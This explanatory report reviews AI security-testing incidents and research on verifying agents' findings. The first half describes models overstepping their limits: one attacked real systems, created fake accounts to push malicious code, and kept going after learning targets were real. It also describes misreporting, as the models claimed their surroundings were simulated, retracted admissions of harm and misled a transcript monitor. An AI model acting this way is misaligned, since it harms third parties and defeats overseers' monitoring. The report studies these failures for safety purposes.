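odds of "real" = (1 ÷ 99) × 243 ≈ 2.5, a probability of about 71%

The estimate stays at 1% if the agent assumes that the simulation is a perfect copy of the internet, because every clue is then equally likely under both explanations. But the prompt gave no reason to expect a perfect copy. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, so a website that responded was already evidence that the prompt might be wrong.

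Critics of the July post argued that the models had rationalised, adopting whatever belief let them continue with the task. They also objected that Anthropic had inferred what Claude believed from what it wrote while working. The post gave the critics some support by acknowledging that a human participant who went to the same lengths as Mythos 5 would probably have realised that this was no longer just an evaluation.

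Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, accepted part of the critics' argument. It named motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task as the two main alignment failures, but said that the set-up had also contributed. It did not settle whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real.

The same post advises testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims like "You do not have internet access". If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and may lead the agent to doubt that the website is real when it should doubt the prompt.

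### Testing whether the reading was biased

For the September assessment, Anthropic showed each tool output that Mythos 5 had received to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly described an output as a sign of the real internet only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. It attributed 72% to the simulation and took no position on the rest.

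Mythos 5 therefore knew enough to recognise the clues, which counts against limited skill as the explanation. But the gap between 79% and 1% overstates the bias. The copies had not seen the prompt's claim that there was no internet, so they had less reason to expect a simulation. They also answered a direct question, while the original model was working on something else and often didn't raise the subject.

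The gap was smaller for the internal research model, which had considered during the run whether it was in a simulation. Its copies judged that 66% of the clues it gathered pointed to the real internet. The original reasoning had put that figure at 31%, with 38% pointing to a simulation and 24% ambiguous. Excluding the ambiguous clues, the original had read 45% as signs of the real internet. Some of the remaining difference could come from a reasonable prior expectation of being in a simulation. The model's mistake was not a fluke, since it concluded that it was in a simulation in 75% of Anthropic's replays of this part of the run.

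The prompt's wording makes it harder to explain how Mythos 5's answers changed over time. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the software, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By around action 250, only about 15% did, and the share was near zero by the upload at around action 1,400. A fair reader misled by the prompt should have started out doubting that the systems were real and become less doubtful as evidence accumulated, but Mythos 5's answers moved in the opposite direction.

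The model's answers also depended on the length and content of the record it was reading. The harness twice replaced the record with a summary. The share of answers acknowledging real effects fell to almost zero after the first summary but rose to about 40% after the second. The model may have been following what it had recently written about a simulation instead of weighing the evidence again.

In some cases, Mythos 5 admitted a chance of real harm when asked, and Anthropic then asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. The follow-up question gave no new information about the target, so it should not have predictably lowered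 an unbiased estimate. Models sometimes change their answers because someone challenges them, but here the change removed a reason to stop.

### When evidence changed the words but not the actions

Anthropic also changed what the models had seen and restarted them from chosen points in the transcripts. Another Claude model simulated the responses to their later actions. The results suggest that a false belief was only part of the problem.

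| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs of the real internet, just before it commits to the upload | Says the target may be real in about 88% of replays instead of 11%, but still acts outside the exercise in about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host is on the public internet | Never attempts the upload by the original route, though 22% of replays look for a simulated one |
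| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems are in scope, immediately before the next action | Stops in 90% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stops in 40% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company is years old | Acts against the company in 67% of replays instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | Acts in 23%, almost always by only reading data |
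| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Never acts |

In the first row, Mythos 5 responded to evidence by becoming far more willing to say that the target might be real, but it was still about as likely to continue. Confirmation bias affects how a reasoner forms beliefs, so it can't explain why a model continues after taking the possibility of real harm seriously. Anthropic's separate finding of recklessness fits this result better.

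Another possible influence is the model's tendency to continue whatever it has been doing. The reminders' effect more than halved after three turns of the model's own activity, and Anthropic suspects that this tendency may also have affected how the model read new evidence. Similarly, Xiao and Yu found that agents continued an unproductive search whether or not the record described it as their own. This tendency could make a model look as though it is defending a belief.

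For Opus 4.7, whether it had permission mattered more than whether the system was real. When asked if it was authorised to access the system, it said yes 75% of the time. When then asked who had authorised it and whether the authorisation covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that the authorisation did not. It could reach the right answer, but when nobody asked, it questioned its permission in only 1.5% of replays.

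### Why Anthropic withdrew its claims about belief

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude "believed" that what it first encountered was part of the simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. It now describes Claude's reasoning as biased towards the conclusion that the internet was simulated.

Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest. But the model's answers contradicted one another, so they could not all have been accurate reports of what it believed. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm (27% compared with 13%) when Anthropic presented the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

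To look beyond the model's written answers, Anthropic used tools that translate its internal activity into words. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, the tool described an internal signal as "this is real". These tools can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

Mythos 5's written reasoning also misled a monitoring model that Anthropic tested, which reads transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the references to a simulation led it to treat the actions as having no real consequences. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

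### The run that stopped

Near the end of its run, the internal research model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped its attack without being prompted. It had already broken into an unrelated organisation's system by then. In July, Anthropic cited the model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism, since this was the most recent of the three models it had discussed.

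The September replays made the decision look much less dependable. Starting from the same point, the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If each further block of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions:

1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ ≈ 43%

Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If they are closely linked, most replays might never have stopped.

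The company's name did matter, since the model never backed away when Anthropic replaced the name with a fictional one. The model always backed away when Anthropic inserted a thought stating that the situation was real, compared with 14% of the time when the inserted thought was neutral. It could therefore act on the right conclusion, but it seldom reached that conclusion firmly enough by itself.

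In another set of replays, the instructions allowed Claude to end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. Every time, it abandoned the task within four turns of its original target shutting down. Much of the harm may have depended on Claude having no acceptable way to report failure.

Anthropic suggested to the model that it had treated clues for a simulation as decisive and explained away the other clues. The model admitted to at least some bias in every answer. These answers are weaker evidence than the replays, because Anthropic described the error in its question and invited the model to agree.

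### A test with deliberate internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate incident in August. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions over 122 runs with seven models, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

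On 23 October, Anthropic published its promised assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had enabled internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection can't explain the behaviour. However, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, which made the task very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules.

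In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. Constantin writes that it continued after being told its targets were real. In Anthropic's replays of the earlier incident, a plain statement that a host was real ended the original line of attack. The source of the warning may explain the difference. The replays put the statement in a tool's output, whereas the model in AISI's test was arguing with a maintainer whom it could dismiss as another simulated character.

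AISI researchers then recreated the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This second finding matches the replays in which stronger evidence changed what the model said but not what it did. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, but the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

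Newer Claude models did better in Anthropic's tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether the improvement came from training or from the models' awareness of being tested. Simulations can't easily settle this. In Anthropic's recreation of the earlier incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake.

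Some evidence suggests that training affects the reasoning itself. One set of training tasks rewards a model for accepting failure. Anthropic left these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now calls that decision a mistake. A version trained on more tasks of this kind averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. A model did the scoring, and the test used only 12 scenarios.

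Nearly all of the detailed evidence on the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which built the models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate them with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, but it had not published its findings by early December 2026. Two other METR documents from that autumn address different questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on that risk report, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

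### What seven harmful runs can show about bias

Anthropic found these runs by searching for real intrusions. The July search covered 141,006 runs, but the seven runs that Anthropic eventually identified don't show how often models reasoned in a biased way. Many of the other runs may never have reached the internet, and a model that reached it, recognised it and stopped would have caused no incident for the search to find. AISI's figure of nine runs out of 43 is a rate, but it measures unsanctioned actions, not misreadings.

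The replays partly make up for the small number of cases, because they show how often a model would repeat a decision. But they start from transcripts chosen for their bad outcomes, usually at a point many hours into the model's work. They are therefore good evidence about what kept these runs going, but much weaker evidence about how often the same behavior would begin in an ordinary security test.

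Confirmation bias is also hard to separate from motivated reasoning. Confirmation bias would favour the belief the model already held, while motivated reasoning would favour whichever belief allowed it to finish the task. For Mythos 5, these were the same belief. Opus 4.7 quickly accepted that the website was real despite what the prompt had said, then found another reason to continue, which hints that it was more attached to the task than to the belief that it was in a simulation. A clearer test would be to tell a model that a simulated system is real and off limits, then give it clues that the system is fake. Confirmation bias would lead the model to dismiss the clues and stay away, while motivated reasoning would lead it to accept them quickly.

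The error in these incidents also differs from a false report of success. Mythos 5 misjudged whether it was attacking real systems, but it could tell that its software had been installed and that the leaked credentials worked. Anthropic did not test whether the same bias affects how a model decides that an exploit has succeeded.

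## What external verification changes

An external check could remove false claims from a security test's report. If the agent learns that the check rejected a claim, it could also choose a better next step, and it might find flaws it would otherwise have missed. A check that runs only after the agent has stopped can only remove false claims, so fewer false claims in reports don't by themselves show that agents search better.

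### What the agent reports

Having fewer false reports matters to the people who review them. Agarwal writes that curl permanently closed its bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting flaws, after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

Moutesidis tested how a verification stage affects reports by comparing ten runs that included the stage with ten that did not. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 5 and attacked Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable practice application. In the verification stage, a second model compared each proposed finding with the evidence the agent had recorded, and fixed code applied that model's verdict. Moutesidis registered the measures and statistical tests before the first run.

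| Median per run | With the stage | Without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings marked false before the report | 2 | 0 | 0.00003 |
| Findings in the report | 16.5 | 17.5 | 0.054 |
| Precision (share of reported findings judged true) | 0.471 | 0.353 | 0.0087 |
| Recall (share of 20 listed flaws reported) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.158 |

The first row is almost true by definition, because removing the stage that rejects findings is bound to reduce rejections. Precision is a better measure of whether the rejections were right. Precision was higher with the stage, but in the median run more than half of the reported findings were still judged false. The two groups also overlapped, as the worst run with the stage scored 0.294 and the best run without it scored 0.476. Recall differed by one flaw on the list, and the study was too small to show that recall was equal.

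Some of the benefit may have come simply from being able to delete findings. Twice, an agent working without the stage recognised a false positive by itself but had no way to withdraw it.

The stage combined a model verifier with fixed acceptance rules, so Moutesidis separated them in a second study of 40 runs. Each of four versions of the agent ran five times on Juice Shop and five times on a small practice service where nearly every finding was true.

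| Version | Median precision on Juice Shop | True findings kept | False findings removed | Rejections by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.400 | 96.2% | 1.7% | 0 |
| Rules only | 0.312 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Verifier only | 0.444 | 98.9% | 17.5% | 11 |
| Both | 0.500 | 93.8% | 22.6% | 18 |

The verifier made 29 rejections and the acceptance rules made none. A separate set of simple text rules, active in every version, wrongly flagged five real findings, and the verifier restored three of them.

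Even so, the verifier let most false findings through. For the version with both parts, the likelihood ratio of a pass is:

0.938 ÷ (1 − 0.226) ≈ 1.21

If a finding had a 50% chance of being real, a pass would therefore raise that chance to only about 55%. The published figures imply that this version's agents proposed 81 true findings and 62 false ones, and that the verifier removed 5 of the true ones and 14 of the false ones. That raised the share of true findings from 57% to 61%, much less than the gap between 0.312 and 0.500 in the table. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in what the agents proposed. Those differences could be due to chance, or the agents may have been more careful because their instructions told them whether the verifier was active.

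Moutesidis had set a target in advance of showing with 95% confidence that the design kept at least 90% of true findings. The design kept 76 of 81, or 93.8%, but missed the target because the lower confidence bound was 87.5%. To meet it with a sample of that size, the design could have lost no more than three findings. One of the five it lost was an account takeover. The verifier couldn't find the exact quote it required because the harness had masked a header in the stored evidence to protect credentials.

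Other strict validators have made similar mistakes. *Chiral Analysis of Smart Contracts* (2026) describes one that rejected 57 of 101 groups of candidate flaws. It wrongly rejected some individual candidates, but a manual review found no clear case where an underlying flaw disappeared from the results.

All of Moutesidis's precision figures come from model judges from the same family as the agents they graded. A human review of the same findings is still pending. In an earlier pilot, correcting how the findings were packaged for the judge moved one version of the agent from the worst precision to the best.

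A related study also gives reason for caution, because a human reviewer didn't reproduce a gain measured by a model judge. In *ABSENTIA*, Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) had agents read the source code of web applications with 30 known access-control flaws. In one version, an agent could report a flaw only after stating what the code was meant to guarantee and describing a request that would violate it. This requirement cut the average number of reports per case from 119 to 77 and, according to the model judge, raised the share of valid reports from 40.5% to 50.8%. A security reviewer then checked a sample without seeing the judge's answers. The reviewer confirmed 42% of the reports made with the requirement and 43% of those made without it, while the judge had confirmed 50% and 43% of the same sample. The sample had only 73 reports, so it can't rule out a real gain.

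The shorter reports may also have left out valid findings. The judge's rates imply about 48 valid findings per case before the requirement and 39 after it, although some may be duplicates. The number of known flaws found did not fall, but that count covers only one flaw per case.

A verifier can do better when it looks at evidence the first agent didn't have. *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks* (2026) describes iFinder, which searches the software behind mobile phone networks for missing checks on incoming messages. Its first agent often overlooked checks that the software had already made on an earlier message. A vetting agent read the code for those earlier messages, which cut false positives from 62 to 19 and kept all 36 real flaws. A pass from the vetting agent had a likelihood ratio of about 3.3, compared with 1.21 in Moutesidis's design, where the verifier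 used evidence the agent had already collected.

iFinder then ran an exploit for each remaining candidate, which reduced the false positives to 12. Those 12 survived because the check accepted any crash as success, even if the exploit had hit a different flaw on the way.

Running the exploit is also a weaker check if the agent built the target. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) describe agents that reported more than 200 flaws in about 25 web applications. The agents had tried an exploit for each flaw on their own local copy of the application. A second round of agents removed about half of the reports, but the researchers still found many false positives among the rest. Some exploits worked only under test settings. Others showed one user reading another's data when both users were supposed to have access.

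### What the agent does next

Moutesidis's verifier twice required an agent to provide better evidence. Each time, the fixed rules had lowered a finding's severity, and the verifier did not restore it until the agent quoted the recorded evidence verbatim. A matching quote proves that the evidence exists, but not that the agent has drawn the right conclusion from it. The cases show that agents changed how they supported their claims, but not that they ran better tests.

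A challenge from a person can prompt new tests. In the study of human testers by Yu and colleagues, one tester couldn't reproduce a reported exploit and told the model, which corrected both the exploit and the report. Two others asked their models to look for missing results, and the models recovered several from their own records. Bajaj and colleagues pushed an agent to validate a claimed flaw in a device's Bluetooth encryption. The agent examined captured traffic, found that the device never activated the code in question, and revised its claim. None of these cases includes a comparison with an unchallenged agent.

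Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, made that kind of comparison outside security. Two small models played 50 text adventure games, each with a two-step goal. A model submitted a plan of up to four commands, and a program ran it. If the plan failed, the model received feedback and tried again, for up to four attempts in all. Ray and Goyal varied only what the feedback contained.

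| Feedback after a failed plan | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error message | 14 (28%) | 8 (16%) |
| Location of the error and observed value | 18 (36%) | 9 (18%) |
| Location, observed value and allowed alternatives, in prose | 35 (70%) | 29 (58%) |
| The same information in labelled fields | 36 (72%) | 29 (58%) |

The fullest feedback raised success by 44 points for Qwen and 42 for Llama, and most of the gain came from the alternatives. Without them, more attempts helped little. On a subset of 15 games with plain error messages, Qwen won four games whether it had four attempts or eight.

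The alternatives may have helped so much because they sometimes contained the solution. In one game, a model tried to open a chest that was already open, and the feedback listed 12 valid commands, including the one to take the object the model needed. The method also depends on the validator detecting the failure. In a small programming test, one wrong answer passed the only visible check, so the model never received feedback.

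A security verifier can often report the location and the observed value, such as which request failed and what the server returned. It usually can't give a complete list of alternatives, as a text game can with its legal commands, because nobody has a list of the requests that would exploit an unknown flaw. If the flaw is already known, as in a benchmark, such a list would give away the answer.

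A verifier that can monitor the target internally can report more than whether an exploit worked. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) describes also giving agents data on which parts of the program an exploit reached. *PoC-Gym* similarly alerts the agent when its exploit never reached the vulnerable code. *Veritas* (2026) describes a validator that repeats the same exploit with closer monitoring when a run is inconclusive. In one iFinder run, the logs showed that the target had rejected a message because its identifier matched no open session, and the agent corrected the identifier.

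When iFinder's exploit-writing agent received the 22 known flaws, it produced working exploits for 19, compared with 8 for a model prompted directly. Feedback accounts for only part of the difference, because the agent also had message formats and other preparation that the directly prompted model lacked.

These methods need source code, a debugger or logs, which a tester attacking a live website from outside rarely has. A client could provide a copy of the site with logging switched on. For the empty search result discussed earlier, the verifier could then list the remaining explanations (no flaw, a malformed request or an expired session) and suggest a control to tell them apart. This would be closer to Ray and Goyal's alternatives than a bare rejection is, but none of these studies tested it.

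Feedback can also derail an agent that is doing well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a critic to predict whether an agent would fail. It was accurate, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of questions that needed several steps to answer, this lowered one model's success by at least 25 points and gave no model a gain. The net effect depends on how many failing runs the feedback rescues and how many successful runs it disrupts:

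change in success = failure rate × rescue rate − success rate × disruption rate

In a pilot with simulated household tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time, and the critic rescued about 12% of failures and disrupted about 56% of successes. The formula gives a gain of about 4.5 percentage points in the success rate. If the agent had failed only half the time, the same rescue and disruption rates would have lowered its success rate by 22 points. At the 81% failure rate in the audit of 360 security-testing runs, they would lower it by about one point, although nobody has measured rescue and disruption rates for security agents.

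The critic didn't explain what was wrong. In *Opera*, Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested more specific feedback on programming tasks. Each note gave the location of a problem, the current behaviour, the required change and a way to verify it. A second call to the critic could block notes that the evidence didn't support.

| Tasks solved by Qwen3.8-27B | No critic | Critic, notes unaudited | Critic, notes audited |
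|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 65.9% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro subset | 75.3% | 78.3% | 79.3% |
| DeepSWE | 32.4% | 36.9% | 41.3% |

The audit accounts for about half of the gain on DeepSWE and two-thirds on Terminal-Bench. The critic was a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so Qwen may also have benefited from that model's skill. When Qwen acted as its own critic on DeepSWE, it still gained 6.2 points, although the extra review used more computing power. Stronger agents generally turned more failures into successes, but they also failed more often on tasks they would otherwise have solved.

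### What the agent can find

Neither of Moutesidis's studies showed a clear effect on discovery. In the 40-run study, the median run on Juice Shop reported 3 of 19 distinct listed flaws for all four versions of the agent. iFinder also found the same number of known flaws, 15 of 22, with and without its two checks.

In the study by Duarte and colleagues, agents found more flaws when they searched more systematically. An agent that explored the code freely found 3 of the 30 flaws. It used an average of 59 of its 200 allowed turns, and in 24 cases it stopped because it considered the job finished. When the harness mapped each application and assigned every entry point for separate review, the same model found 18. It found 19 when the harness also required a violating request, but that difference could be chance. The first agent would not have learned from a check on each reported flaw how much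 code it had left unread.

A clear sign of success might encourage an agent to keep looking. In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, Wiz Research and Irregular tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten challenges based on real incidents. Each challenge had a flag that marked success, and the models solved nine. The researchers observed that without such a sign, agents tended to produce more false positives, exaggerate the severity of minor findings and struggle to recognise meaningful access. They also thought flags pushed agents to continue after partial progress.

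These observations fit the audit results, but Wiz Research and Irregular report no rates or matched runs with and without flags. Even their broader test, in which agents searched a whole domain for targets, used flags. The models also date from mid-to-late 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

The closest example to a test without a flag is a single real investigation. An agent was given three web directories as starting points and made about 500 tool calls in an hour without finding the cause of a security incident. A person then searched with a much longer list of possible addresses and found an exposed administration page in about five minutes. The agent had no successful exploit for a verifier to check. With a flag, it might have known that it hadn't finished, but not that it was looking in the wrong place.

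Agents can also earn credit for flags they obtain in unintended ways. One agent ran out of ideas for attacking its target, then found the flag in a database that the researchers had left exposed by mistake and submitted it.

Verification can increase discovery indirectly by making repeated attempts worthwhile. In three of the challenges, agents found the flag in only 30–60% of runs. If each run has an independent 30% chance, five runs have a combined chance of:

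1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

The flag shows which run succeeded. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) reports that repeated runs substantially raised the recall of some penetration-testing agents, but other set-ups accumulated so many false positives that repetition could become impractical. A more thorough search creates the same problem. When Duarte and colleagues' agents reviewed every entry point, the model judge confirmed 40.5% of their reports, down from 73.6%.

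Work on the Firefox browser suggests that reliable checks might help agents find many real bugs. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, helped by "task verifiers", tools that confirm whether an agent's output achieves its goal. The agent could use their feedback while it was still searching. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that earlier attempts to have models such as GPT-4 read the code produced too many false positives to be practical at scale. Mozilla later built a harness in which agents write and run test cases, and a single Firefox release included fixes for 271 bugs found with Mythos Preview.

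Mozilla credits both the harness and the better models, and neither company reports running the same model with and without the check. Firefox is also an unusually favourable target, because tools that detect memory errors can confirm many of its serious bugs automatically. Those tools can't confirm access-control flaws, which don't cause memory errors.
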